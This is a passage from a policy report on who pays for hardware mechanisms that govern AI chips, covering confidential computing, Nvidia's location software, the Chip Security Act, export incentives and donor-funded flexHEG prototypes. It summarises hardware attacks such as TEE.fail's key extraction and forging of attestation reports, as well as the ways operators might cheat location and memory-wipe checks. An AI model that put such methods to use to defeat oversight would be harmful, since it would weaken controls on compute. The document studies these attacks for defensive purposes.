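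Nvidia pays for the circuits and firmware and recovers the cost in the price of the chip. AMD and Intel do the same, and cloud companies charge for the service. A governance mechanism could reuse the key, the signed report and the published reference values. The prototype location check on the H100 depends on that key.

In confidential mode, the H100 turns off its performance counters because a spy could use them to infer something about the data. The cheapest form of metering would read those counters, so customers are paying for a feature that disables measurements a regulator would want.

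Confidential computing is also weak against an owner who can physically tamper with the server. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that places a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. On AMD servers they recovered keys belonging to software in the protected area, and on Intel servers they extracted the keys that the processor uses to sign its reports. With the Intel keys they could pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one, including in systems with Nvidia GPUs, though they didn't extract a key from a GPU. Intel and AMD do not promise to stop people who can open the server. Most cloud customers accept this because a cloud company caught tampering would lose its business, but a smuggler has no such reputation to protect.

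Caliptra is a shared design for a root of trust, the small part of a chip that starts first and provides the basis for trusting everything that starts after it. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia began the project in 2022 and publish the circuit design and firmware for anyone to use without a licence fee. When the chip powers on, Caliptra checks the signature on its own firmware and records a fingerprint of the other firmware the chip loads. It also derives signing keys by combining those fingerprints with a secret unique to the chip. Altered firmware therefore produces a different key, which lets an outsider detect the change.

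The four companies share the cost by contributing engineers to the common design, and each pays to fit the block into its own chips. This is fairly consistent with the theory that firms underpay for public goods, because Google and Microsoft benefit directly. They buy server chips in enormous numbers and need to know that nobody altered the firmware before delivery. One open design lets them examine a single root of trust instead of a different secret one from each supplier, which is probably worth more to them than their share of the engineering. Caliptra also did little to make a mandate more likely, so the chipmakers had no reason to hold back.

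Caliptra's open design could also help governance. A foreign government asked to rely on an American chip's signature could study the circuit that produces it, though it would still need a way to confirm that the chip matches the published design. On its own, Caliptra can't locate a chip, count its operations or stop it from running. Both the chip's vendor and its owner can sign the firmware, which gives the owner some control. That suits a cloud company that wants to control its own servers, but an export-control officer would want someone other than the vendor or owner to hold some of that control.

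### Nvidia's location software

Some companies have their own reasons to track their chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites a Reuters report, based on two sources, that Alphabet tracks its in-house AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft. Alphabet both owns the chips and tracks them, so nobody involved has a motive to cheat.

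Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a product for other owners, in December 2025. Customers install the free, open-source software, which gathers data from their servers and reports to a service that Nvidia manages. The company promoted it in May as a way to see all of one's GPUs around the world, monitor their health and confirm their integrity cryptographically, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Faulty GPUs are expensive, so an operator might well install it without caring about export controls. The system estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

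The software was optional for its first year. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced a wider compliance programme that will require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use it. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery, and is appointing a chief compliance officer who reports to both the board and the chief executive, Jensen Huang. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that Bloomberg's reporters saw a shift, since the company had opposed tighter controls in the past.

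No law required Nvidia to do this, but it was under pressure from Congress. House investigators questioned Huang for more than 11 hours the next day. Two days later, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). A tracking requirement was also probably about to become law, so Nvidia had little left to gain by holding back.

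The main difference between Fleet Intelligence and the system CSET recommends is that Fleet Intelligence has no independent checker. Nvidia designs the chip, writes the software, manages the service and profits from the sale. Stanciuc reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security uses Nvidia's records in its audits, but those audits depend on Nvidia keeping the records properly. Customers can read the open-source code, which should reassure them about what it sends, but they can also alter their own copies, so a report can be trusted only to the extent that the GPU itself has signed it. Customers can also switch the software off. Nvidia can respond by refusing to sell them more chips, which is a serious threat to a growing cloud company but not to a shell company that planned to buy only once.

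Coverage is still modest. The tool monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about as many as one leading developer may use to train a single model. The new requirement will extend coverage, but not to every kind of foreign buyer, and smugglers can go through the kinds it leaves out.

Development costs can't explain why Nvidia didn't do this sooner. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that the firmware update for location checks would cost under $1 million. It puts a worldwide network of 100 to 500 landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or $25,000 per server, roughly the price of one H100. Spread over the 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence already monitors, the network would cost $25 to $125 per chip per year. CSIS also lists the costs of audits, incident response and coordination between departments, without estimating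 them, and sees no clear commercial gain for the firms.

CSIS thinks chipmakers worry more about losing customers' trust, and they have some reason to. In July 2025, when no tracking requirement existed, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. The regulators cited claims by unnamed American experts that Nvidia could track and remotely disable its chips, as well as US lawmakers' call for tracking (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia denied that its products had backdoors and said there was no such thing as a good secret backdoor (Taipei Times, 2025). A location check that customers install themselves is not secret and gives Nvidia no control over the chip, but Nvidia could reasonably doubt that a Chinese regulator would treat it differently from a backdoor.

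### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade body whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November Representative Bill Foster of Illinois, a cosponsor of the Act, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that the company could do what the bill would require. He remembered their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this".

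Foster said that Nvidia put nothing in writing, and Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that the company did not answer the magazine's requests to confirm his account. The evidence is therefore Foster's memory of private conversations, and he wants the bill to pass. As a physicist who has designed chips, he is better placed than most politicians to follow such conversations. He made a similar claim in 2025, before these talks came to light, when he told Reuters that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. The independent experts Reuters consulted agreed. Newsroom America adds that he never asked Nvidia's staff why the company wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily.

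Both statements could be honest, because "feasible" depends on what the check has to achieve. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the bill, argues that owners can easily fake a location that the device reports about itself, and that delay-based methods are often unreliable for precise positioning. That criticism is fair for any system that has to identify a building. Enforcing export controls mostly requires knowing which country the chip is in, and a quick signed reply can rule out a distant country as long as the chip's key is still secret. This also answers the critics in CSIS's paper who expect smugglers to defeat timing checks with proxies or artificial delays.

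Other objections in the two papers are harder to answer. Owners keep some machines offline for good reasons, and large cloud companies leave some of their chips idle, so a missing reply is weak evidence of smuggling. Knowing that a chip is in Singapore doesn't reveal whether it belongs to a regional cloud company or to a Chinese firm's shell company. The Center also fears that attackers could exploit a flaw in the mechanism to locate chips in American military and government systems, or even disable them. Disabling is more of a concern with a kill switch than with a signed reply, but any new service that listens for outside messages could be attacked.

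Fleet Intelligence, which runs on more than 100,000 GPUs, has since weakened the association's case. The tool has now been tested in ordinary commercial use, and Nvidia would be unlikely to impose an infeasible one on its own customers. But those customers have had little reason to deceive it. A smuggling control has to work against owners who are trying to cheat, and it is still unknown how well the tool would do so. When Reuters asked in December 2025 whether the technology could prevent smuggling, Nvidia would not elaborate.

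### Companies that would gain from a mandate

In June 2026 six companies wrote to congressional leaders in support of the Chip Security Act. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (Perlo, 2026) describes them as specialists in tracking international shipments of sensitive technology. The companies argued that verification would bring chipmakers "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions", and new markets. NBC News pointed out that the signatories, among them GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, would probably benefit from the requirements.

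GeoComply has the most obvious interest. It checks where internet users are, so that streaming services such as Amazon Prime Video and the BBC show programmes only where they hold the rights, and FanDuel takes bets only where betting is legal. Much of its gambling business exists because American states require operators to prove that a player is inside the state. A similar requirement for AI chips would give the company, whose investors include the private-equity firm Blackstone, another market. Its chief executive, Kip Levin, told NBC that honest buyers could prove that they comply, and that officials could then approve larger deals.

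Multibeam makes machines that draw circuit patterns on silicon with beams of electrons. Because the beam needs no fixed template, it can write a different identity into each chip. Fortaegis sells hardware security. All of this technology has uses outside AI governance, so these firms risk much less on the Act than a start-up with no other product would. Their spending on AI chips in particular is not public, and their total funding would be a poor guide to it.

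A specialist supplier faces a simpler decision than a chipmaker, because a mandate costs it nothing. It should invest when the chance of a mandate, multiplied by what it would earn under one, exceeds the cost of preparing. If preparing costs $5 million and a mandate would bring in $40 million, the supplier should invest if the chance of a mandate is above one in eight. It also gains if a good demonstration makes the mandate more likely.

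However, the $40 million figure holds only if exporters have to buy something. Under the June draft of the Act they could offer audits or signed statements instead, and Nvidia already gives away its own location software, Fleet Intelligence. Outside suppliers would have very little to sell if a rule accepted that software as sufficient, so they have a commercial reason to press for independent checking as well as for the mandate itself. Independent checking is a sound idea anyway, but the Commerce Department should expect to hear arguments for it from companies that would profit from it. CSIS recommends that NIST review the technology first, partly to separate credible products from the unproven claims of start-ups.

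### Easier exports as a reward

The signatories promised faster approvals and larger sales, but this was a prediction, since the Act doesn't grant either. The government could make the prediction come true by attaching easier export terms to governed chips, which would reward chipmakers with market access instead of public money. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, sets out the most detailed version of this idea. When Burga wrote it, a January 2025 rule let a company in a partly restricted country import up to 1,700 H100s, or their equivalent, each year without an export licence. He proposed cutting this limit to 200 for less trusted destinations, including Malaysia, Singapore and India, and keeping it at 1,700 for chips with certified security features.

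Certification would cover a whole chip model, so a maker would not have to apply again for each shipment. To earn it, the maker would have to show either that officials can regularly check that the chip has not been moved somewhere forbidden, or that the chip becomes much less useful for forbidden work such as training powerful models. The feature would also have to resist or reveal tampering and be costly to defeat. Under Burga's draft text, location checks would qualify 60 days after publication and performance limits after 10 months. The burden of proof would fall on the maker because the Bureau of Industry and Security lacks the staff to test everything. The maker would also have to report any successful tampering it learned of, and the Bureau could withdraw the certificate if the protection failed.

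Burga values 1,700 chips at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. At that price, the 1,500 that depend on certification would be worth up to $37.5 million a year in sales to each customer. If the seller keeps 70% of that after manufacturing costs, one customer who used the whole allowance would bring in about $26 million, nearly twice the $13.5 million that CSIS's highest figures imply for the first year of a location system. This estimate is generous because it counts sales that would have gone ahead anyway under an ordinary licence. If half would have, the gain falls to $13 million, and the seller needs a second customer to cover the cost. The gain also shrinks when chips are scarce, because a maker that can sell everything it produces at home loses little by selling less to Malaysia.

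So a handful of customers would be enough to cover the cost of a location check. It is much harder to say whether the reward would cover a tamper-resistant enclosure or a new circuit, because chipmakers don't publish what those would cost. Burga also rules out the largest reward, relaxing controls on China or Russia in return for security features, because a determined state might defeat those features.

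His precedent is a 2016 rule under which the Bureau stopped treating transfers of some sensitive technical data as exports if the sender encrypted the data to a high standard. The large American cloud companies now offer services that meet the standard and advertise that they do. This shows that firms will build to a specification to avoid paperwork, but the cloud companies had an easier task than chipmakers would, because good encryption already existed and customers wanted it.

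The reward is the difference between what a seller may export with the feature and without it. If the government raises the limit to 1,700 for every chip, the $37.5 million disappears, even though trade is freer and sellers are better off. Burga's proposal ran into a similar problem in May 2025, when the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the January rule, which contained the limit he wanted to make conditional.

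Later concessions rewarded payments and alliances instead. The Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China for a 25% fee to the US government, and moved such sales from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) eased controls on the United Arab Emirates in recognition of its status as a defence partner. It took the country off two restricted lists, one of which Burga's draft would have used to decide which buyers needed certified chips. There may have been good diplomatic reasons for both decisions, but a chipmaker that saw what opened these markets might reasonably spend additional money on lobbying instead of engineering.

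Tighter rules can restore the reward for voluntary verification. In November 2026 the Bureau began requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers now faced a new and time-consuming layer of compliance, though he couldn't yet say whether it would slow business. He said his company would certainly promise to install Fleet Intelligence if that would help it get approval. This shows demand from a seller for a governance feature, but the demand depends entirely on the licence requirement. The Bureau could strengthen that demand by publishing how much faster it will decide, or how many more chips it will allow, when the buyer accepts verification. CSIS has doubts about the Act, but it also favours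 rewarding voluntary verification with simpler access.

### Where private spending stops

Companies have paid to bring signed chip identities and firmware reports to volume production. They have also put location software into everyday use, and Nvidia is paying to maintain it for now. Red-teaming that treats the chip's owner as the attacker remains a gap. Nvidia is setting up a team to test the national security risks of its products, services and customers, which might fill part of that gap, but a regulator would have to rely on whatever the company chose to disclose.

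Ordinary customers have no reason to ask for a chip that stops working when a licence expires, counts its operations for a regulator, or sits in an enclosure that shows when it has been opened. These features restrict the buyer for somebody else's benefit, and the enclosure also makes repairs harder. FlexHEG would restrict buyers further, because other people could change the chip's rules after the sale. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, which might eventually create a market for chips that stop working when their licence expires. Workload attestation could find buyers sooner if AI developers had to prove to one another that they were keeping an agreement, but they have made no such agreement yet.

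## Philanthropic grants

A donor can pay for a mechanism that no company could profitably develop, because a donor doesn't have to sell it. Most of the publicly known philanthropic money comes from two efforts. In 2024 three funders working through the Survival and Flourishing Fund set aside about $4.1 million for flexHEG, and in 2025 Longview Philanthropy planned to award $2 million to $10 million for hardware-enabled mechanisms. Both relied mainly on push funding, which pays for research effort whether or not it succeeds. Most of the 2024 money went to small engineering firms, and their most visible work now concerns equipment outside the AI chip.

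### How donors came to pay for hardware

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, describes an early project in *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023). It worked with the start-up Mithril Security on software for a company that leases its model to a customer it doesn't trust. The software ran the model in a protected area of an Intel processor, so the customer could use the model but not copy it. The owner received reliable readings of how much computing the customer did and could switch the model off. FLI and Mithril released the code in November 2023 and said it was not ready for real use. It ran on general-purpose processors, which are slow for AI, and some hardware attacks could still defeat it. The TEE.fail researchers carried out such an attack on Intel servers two years later.

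FlexHEG needed new hardware as well as software. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) set out the design on 23 August. Two of its four authors worked at the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, but within weeks private donors were inviting proposals to build flexHEG.

### The 2024 flexHEG round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) invited projects that would produce documented prototypes within 12 months. The Fund wanted a secure processor that checks every instruction sent to the AI chip against rules that several parties can jointly update. It also wanted an enclosure that detects tampering and disables the chip, with its own power source so that the protection keeps working when the machine is unplugged. Applicants could propose one component, a whole system, a paper design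 or an attempt to break somebody else's design.

Engineers often grade a technology's readiness on a scale from level 1, a basic principle, to level 9, a system proven in ordinary operation. The Fund expected projects to start at levels 2 to 4, which run from a formulated idea to a component that works in a laboratory, and wanted them to finish at level 6 or 7, with a prototype demonstrated in realistic conditions.

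By default, grantees had to publish their designs and code for anyone to use, though the Fund would make exceptions for parts such as tamper-evident seals, which may work less well if an attacker has the designs. Companies could apply without giving up shares. The Fund also said it might pay a bonus for finishing by an agreed date, which was a small element of pull funding (money promised for a result and paid only on delivery).

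The Fund set the amounts using what it calls the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Four recommenders read the applications, and each stated, for every applicant, how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. Suppose a recommender thinks the first $300,000 for an enclosure project is worth 10 points per $100,000 and anything beyond that only 3, while a processor project is worth 6 points per $100,000 throughout. A recommender with $500,000 to allocate would give $300,000 to the enclosure and $200,000 to the processor. The funders similarly state how much they value deferring to each recommender. Software then simulates many ways of delegating the money, the recommenders revise their numbers as they talk to one another, and the funders make final adjustments.

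The process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that all of them find acceptable. That seems sensible for an immature technology, where a committee's average opinion could easily rule out unusual ideas, but it means that a grant does not show that experts agree. No recommender used the option to publicly disown a grant they disliked.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund announced the results at the end of 2024. The funders were Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, with $2.7 million; FLI, with $1 million; and Blake Borgeson, a co-founder of the drug-discovery company Recursion, with $0.4 million. The total slightly exceeded the Fund's advertised range of $1 million to $4 million. The table gives the recommended grants in thousands of dollars.

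| Recipient | Tallinn | FLI | Borgeson | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodo Design | 1,094 | 0 | 135 | 1,229 |
| Earendil, Security Layers Project | 682 | 0 | 96 | 778 |
| Earendil, Standards Infrastructure Project | 547 | 0 | 17 | 564 |
| University of Southern California | 0 | 493 | 19 | 512 |
| TamperSec | 376 | 0 | 85 | 461 |
| Oregon State University | 0 | 254 | 17 | 271 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | 0 | 209 | 24 | 233 |
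| Mila, an AI institute in Quebec | 0 | 23 | 6 | 29 |
| Center for AI Safety | 0 | 21 | 1 | 22 |

The Fund warned that some of these grants might fall through for practical reasons. If all went ahead, three small firms received $3.03 million, or 74% of the money. Earendil got the most, $1.34 million over two projects. Universities and Mila received just over a quarter.

All of Tallinn's money went to companies, and all of FLI's went to universities and non-profits. Because the split exactly follows the recipients' legal status, it probably reflects which kinds of grant each funder could make most easily rather than a disagreement over who would do the best work.

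### What the grantees have done since

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm in Sheffield, is the easiest grantee to follow. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot system, running on a rack of Nvidia H200s, that tests whether a data centre is doing the work its operator says it is. The operator declares the work, and a network tap (a device that copies data passing along a cable) records what goes in and out. A verifier then reruns some of the declared work on separate machines and compares the answers. If they don't match, the operator has probably run something else.

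An operator could still hide data for undeclared work in spare memory, so the verifier may want proof that the memory has been emptied. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* describes a method in which the verifier sends a random starting value, and the operator's machine uses it to calculate enough data to fill its entire memory. The verifier then asks for pieces of that data from random places and allows very little time for each reply. If the machine returns every piece in time, its memory has no room for anything else.

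A cheat would keep only some of the data and recalculate the rest on request. Let q be the number of hashes (short scrambling calculations) that the machine can do before a reply is due, and γ the smallest number needed to rebuild a missing piece. The wipe is secure if

q < γ.

Amodo's server processor computed 40.9 million hashes a second, so q is 40,900 if it has a millisecond to reply. Amodo built the data so that γ was 65,536. Extra security makes the wipe slower, because most of the hashes are intermediate steps that the verifier can't safely ask about. Covering 130 gibibytes of memory with one large structure would have taken about 2,000 hashes for each place to fill, or some 61 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller blocks brought the estimate down to 43 minutes for a tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. That estimate leaves out the disks, which Amodo thinks could take more than 24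 hours. Amodo has since corrected its first published times, which left out part of the security requirement.

The donors asked grantees to publish in the hope that others would use their work, and other researchers are already doing so. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* includes memory wiping among its defences against cheating and links to Amodo's tests.

It is harder to say how much of this work the 2024 grant paid for, because Amodo's accounts don't name a funder and the work has moved away from flexHEG to some extent. A network tap is not strictly a hardware-enabled mechanism, because it sits outside the chip and its enclosure. It is also useful only if the operator agrees to host it, which an operator might do under a treaty but a smuggler would not.

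TamperSec makes secure enclosures for AI hardware. jonathan h's hiring notice on the forum LessWrong shows the company looking for two engineers and someone to develop the business, so it was trying to find customers as well as build a prototype. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), the write-up of a security conference talk, describes a related experiment. The speaker tested ways to physically destroy a GPU when somebody tampers with it, so that no one can extract its keys. Some arrangements destroyed the chip and others left it intact. A product would need safety certification before anyone could ship or install it. The speaker thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Good Forever Foundation for funding but doesn't say which grant.

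Earendil received the largest sum, but there seems to be no prominent public account of what its two projects produced. The university grants are hard to trace because money for a laboratory's general support mixes with its other income. The Fund labelled every grant in the round as general support. It had asked applicants to name delivery dates and conditions for success but did not publish these with the awards, so an outsider can't check how many projects met the 12-month target.

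Amodo has also graded the whole field's progress on checking AI work by recomputation. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, Amodo found good progress on the algorithms but rated physical security, the security of the verifier's own servers and assurance that taps are properly installed as "not on track". It also found that red-teaming of recomputation had not started. Early funding has therefore most advanced the parts that a few engineers can develop with a rack of servers.

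### Longview's 2025 call

Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, which closed in June 2025, covered more than flexHEG. It listed five kinds of work:

- designs and prototypes, above all of location verification, offline licensing, limits on how fast data can leave a machine, and sensors that infer what a chip is doing from its power use or heat;
- tamper-resistant enclosures that fit existing Nvidia GPUs;
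- red-teaming of both new mechanisms and the security features that chips already have;
- a single organisation to build flexHEG;
- workshops and conferences.

The data limits are meant to prevent theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A leading model's weights fill hundreds of gigabytes. If a server can send only one megabyte a second, copying 500 gigabytes takes almost six days, which gives the owner time to notice. Such a limit is easy to write in software but hard to protect from an insider with administrator rights, so Longview suggested contests between teams that build limiters and teams that try to get around them.

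Longview also wanted a prototype location check that could place a chip to within 100 to 500 kilometres and work across many data centres. The existing H100 prototype relied on the server's main processor, which belongs to the chip's owner, and Longview wanted to remove that weakness. It wanted someone to test whether an attacker could extract the chip's key, too.

For enclosures, Longview used Aarne and colleagues' classification of adversaries. Minimal adversaries, such as ordinary companies, don't look for ways to break the rules. Covert adversaries will cheat if they expect to get away with it, and overt adversaries don't much care about being seen. Longview thought hardware was unnecessary against the first group and would probably fail against the last, so it focused on covert adversaries. This makes the engineering cheaper because an enclosure that reliably shows signs of entry can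 deter them even if a skilled attacker can open it. The 2024 round had a more expensive goal, which was to make large-scale attacks unattractive even to a state.

Applicants had to show that their work could be in use within one to five years. Longview preferred firmware updates and retrofits to anything that required a new chip design. It strongly preferred open-source results, though it would also fund companies with a plausible plan to sell a mechanism to chipmakers or AI developers.

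Longview recognised that the big chipmakers might design and manufacture whatever mechanisms come into use. It therefore asked each applicant to explain how outside work would influence them, and offered four routes. A team could build a mechanism for near-term use, perhaps as a business that sells to chipmakers. It could build a proof of concept to show chipmakers, AI developers and policymakers that an idea works. It could also answer a technical question that a later developer will face, or write the protocols for using a mechanism in software. The first route is risky because the manufacturer may reject an outsider's product and make its own, as W. R. Grace discovered with its exhaust controls, but a proof of concept is useful even if that happens.

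Longview Philanthropy does not appear to have published a list of awards from the call. It later said that its AI team had helped start the field of hardware-enabled mechanisms in 2025, a year in which Longview directed more than $50 million to all causes. It sends reports on its private funds only to their donors, partly so that it can support confidential projects. The grants may well exist, but outsiders cannot add them up or learn from any that failed.

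There is also no public sign that anyone has founded the flexHEG organisation. Longview had proposed a focused research organisation, a temporary non-profit with full-time staff and one technical goal, and was still looking for people to lead it when the call went out. It had in mind a first grant of $2 million to $10 million, the same range as the budget for the whole call, so a large grant could have used up all the money unless Longview found more elsewhere.

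### Where grants fall short

If a hardware engineer costs $300,000 a year, the $4.1 million grant round pays for fewer than 14 engineer-years, and TamperSec's share pays for about one and a half. The round is less than 1% of the estimated $540 million cost of designing a 5-nanometre chip, so grants do not cover integration.

The 2024 round's budget looks small even for a prototype. The Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, whose author also worked on the longer flexHEG reports, proposes a programme of about $30 million over three years to reach readiness level 5 or 6. That is seven times the money and three times as long as the 2024 round allowed, for a slightly lower target. The 2024 target was almost certainly too optimistic. The essay also warns that a "disconnected collection of academic grants" would probably produce slow, scattered work with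 little relevance to the latest hardware. The Fund's nine grants, spread over nine institutions and firms, partly fit that description, although most of the money went to engineering companies.

A firm with a one-year grant must start looking for more money after a few months, and a specialist with a secure job at a chip company may not want to leave it for a post that could end so soon. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Tom Milton estimated in August 2026 that only about 15 engineers worldwide worked full-time on verification for international agreements, and that total spending on the technology to date was under £15 million and possibly as little as £5 million. Milton runs Amodo and was asking the British government to fund the field, so he had a reason to emphasise how small it was. But Naci Cankaya also describes a tiny field short of talent and money in *All hands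 on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, written after a workshop in Berkeley that FLI had initiated and about 40 people attended.

If Milton's figures include the 2024 round, that round made up between a fifth and two-thirds of all spending. Tallinn provided two-thirds of the round, and FLI, which he co-founded, provided another quarter. He could therefore set the whole field back by changing his mind, and researchers whose ideas he doesn't like have few other places to apply.

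More money would not solve the problem of access. Longview listed firmware updates among the quick and cheap options, but Nvidia's GPUs accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so a grantee can write an update but can't install it on a customer's chip without Nvidia's signature. One of Longview's suggestions for improving the location check, having Nvidia's hardware sign the reply directly, also needs Nvidia's cooperation. Retrofits that leave the chip unmodified don't, which helps explain researchers' interest in them. The approach that came out of the Berkeley workshop uses devices outside the chips and is meant to work even if neither side trusts the other's processors. *Fingerprinting AI Cluster I/O Without Trusted Processors* (2026) likewise looks for undeclared work by examining the data entering and leaving a cluster. If such systems succeed, a treaty could rely on them without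 waiting for Nvidia, but they would do little for export controls on chips whose buyers refuse monitoring.

Lack of access hinders red-teaming least, because anyone who buys a GPU can attack it without permission. The TEE.fail attack on servers needed only cheap equipment. Longview was particularly interested in flaws in the silicon itself, which a chipmaker can fix only in its next generation of chips. Finding such a flaw can change a chipmaker's plans at very little cost to the donor. Milton thinks that testing against state attackers, however, requires the experience of government security agencies.

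### Donors who also pay for advocacy

Chipmakers can also object, with some basis, that the people who pay for prototypes want regulation. Longview says that in 2025 its AI team supported US policy advocacy as well as hardware-enabled mechanisms, though it doesn't say whether any of the advocacy money went towards chip mandates. FLI openly campaigns for government control of advanced AI, and it hoped its 2023 demonstration would encourage "both chipmakers and policymakers" to put better security features into future hardware. A prototype makes a mandate easier to write, so a chipmaker could reasonably see a donor's prototype as part of a campaign for one.

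Donors who want a mandate have a reason to fund demonstrations that are likely to work and to lose interest in tests that might weaken the case for one, though the measurements they fund can still be accurate. Chipmakers have the opposite bias when they tell Congress that something is infeasible, and they know more about the chips. The best protection is to have someone other than the developer control the test. Lucid Computing, a start-up that is fitting verification equipment to 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute in Europe, has agreed to this. The institute writes the plan of attack without showing it to Lucid first, and before testing begins the two agree on rules for publishing results, including results that show the system failing. Donors could make the same terms a condition of their grants, with little downside beyond the risk of funding a test whose results they don't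 like.

### Small grants that bring in larger sums

Donors don't need enough money to develop a chip themselves. The Institute for Progress essay argues that a research programme should demonstrate feasibility, help the industry agree on standards and then let companies build the mechanisms. If a $4 million grant round raises the chance of someone else's $100 million investment by more than four percentage points, it brings in more than it costs on average. A donor who thinks the mechanism is worth having may consider that a good bet even though it will usually fail.

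The Chip Security Act would strengthen this argument, because finishing a prototype before the act becomes law could allow its first rule to require more, and companies would then have to pay for the rest. Location verification comes closest to showing that this can happen. After a demonstration on a few H100s, lawmakers wrote ping-based checks into the June draft, and Nvidia now requires some foreign customers to run location software. The demonstration was not the only likely cause, since Nvidia was also facing a smuggling scandal and had customers who wanted to monitor their GPUs.

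FlexHEG has not had that kind of success. Two years after the grants, no chipmaker has announced plans to build it. The people working on verification are looking mainly to governments for the next, larger round of funding. Longview's call invited proposals to plan a much bigger tamper-resistance programme of the kind DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, might run. Milton suggests that Britain spend £10 million, roughly three times the value of the 2024 round.

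## Government research programmes

Governments can spend far more on research than the donors who have paid for chip governance so far. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), published in June, combines more than £1.1 billion of public and private money, over a hundred times what Milton asked Britain to spend on verification. But very little public research money anywhere is explicitly for chip governance. Most public funding for chip research goes toward faster or cheaper chips, and a smaller part goes toward hardware security, which usually means protecting a chip's owner from attackers. Some of that security work would be useful in a governed chip, although the officials who commissioned it did not intend to let outsiders check on the owner.

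### How public money reaches hardware

A government can support a hardware developer with a grant, a prototype agreement or access to a test laboratory. A research grant is push funding, which pays for work whatever its result, and it usually lets the team decide how to use its time. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds speculative research, offers £100,000 to £3 million for projects of 3 to 18 months in its *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026).

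A prototype agreement is closer to a purchase. The agency specifies a device, pays as the developer meets milestones, and receives something it can test. The US Defense Department can sign such agreements outside its normal purchasing rules. If it held a competition at the start and the prototype works, it can award the same developer a production contract directly. This arrangement suits a mechanism the government would use itself, but a production contract is worth little to the maker of an add-on for Nvidia's chips if Nvidia won't cooperate.

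A test laboratory mainly provides equipment, engineers and users. It helps most when a team has a working device but no data centre to test it in, which is often the case for small firms developing verification hardware.

### Britain's hardware programmes

The £18 million Hardware Security R&D Programme is the part of the UK plan closest to governance, and it makes up less than 2% of the plan's total. It is meant to bring government, industry and universities together on problems such as memory security, and to help research results reach commercial products. Even so, £18 million is more than Milton's highest estimate of what the world had spent on verification technology for international agreements, and more than four times the 2024 flexHEG round.

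The plan presents secure hardware as a way to protect sensitive information and make companies more willing to adopt AI. None of the programme's published aims concerns verifying or limiting how an owner uses a chip. In December the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026) announced a Secure Hardware Lab, to be run with money from the programme by lowRISC, a Cambridge non-profit that develops open-source chip designs. The lab will help British companies make products that better resist cyber attacks.

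LowRISC incubated OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust that does much the same job as Caliptra, and Google and others now use OpenTitan. This experience is relevant because FlexHEG would need a secure processor whose design foreign engineers can inspect, and few organisations have taken an open security chip from research to wide use. The government could make the new lab much more useful for governance by asking it to test some designs against attacks by the chip's owner. That would require extra equipment and specialists in physical attacks, but not a new institution.

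ARIA's *The Scaling Inference Lab* describes another possible test site. ARIA has put £50 million into the Lab, and the government has raised its own contribution from £20 million to £25 million. CommonAI, the non-profit that runs the Lab, builds racks of AI equipment that each contain one unproven technology, such as a new accelerator, memory or network link. Users run models on each rack, and engineers compare its performance with that of commercial systems.

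FlexHEG needs testing because its effect on performance is still unknown. The Lab could measure that effect by running the same model on a rack with the secure processor and on one without it. Network taps would be easier to test because they don't require any change to the chips.

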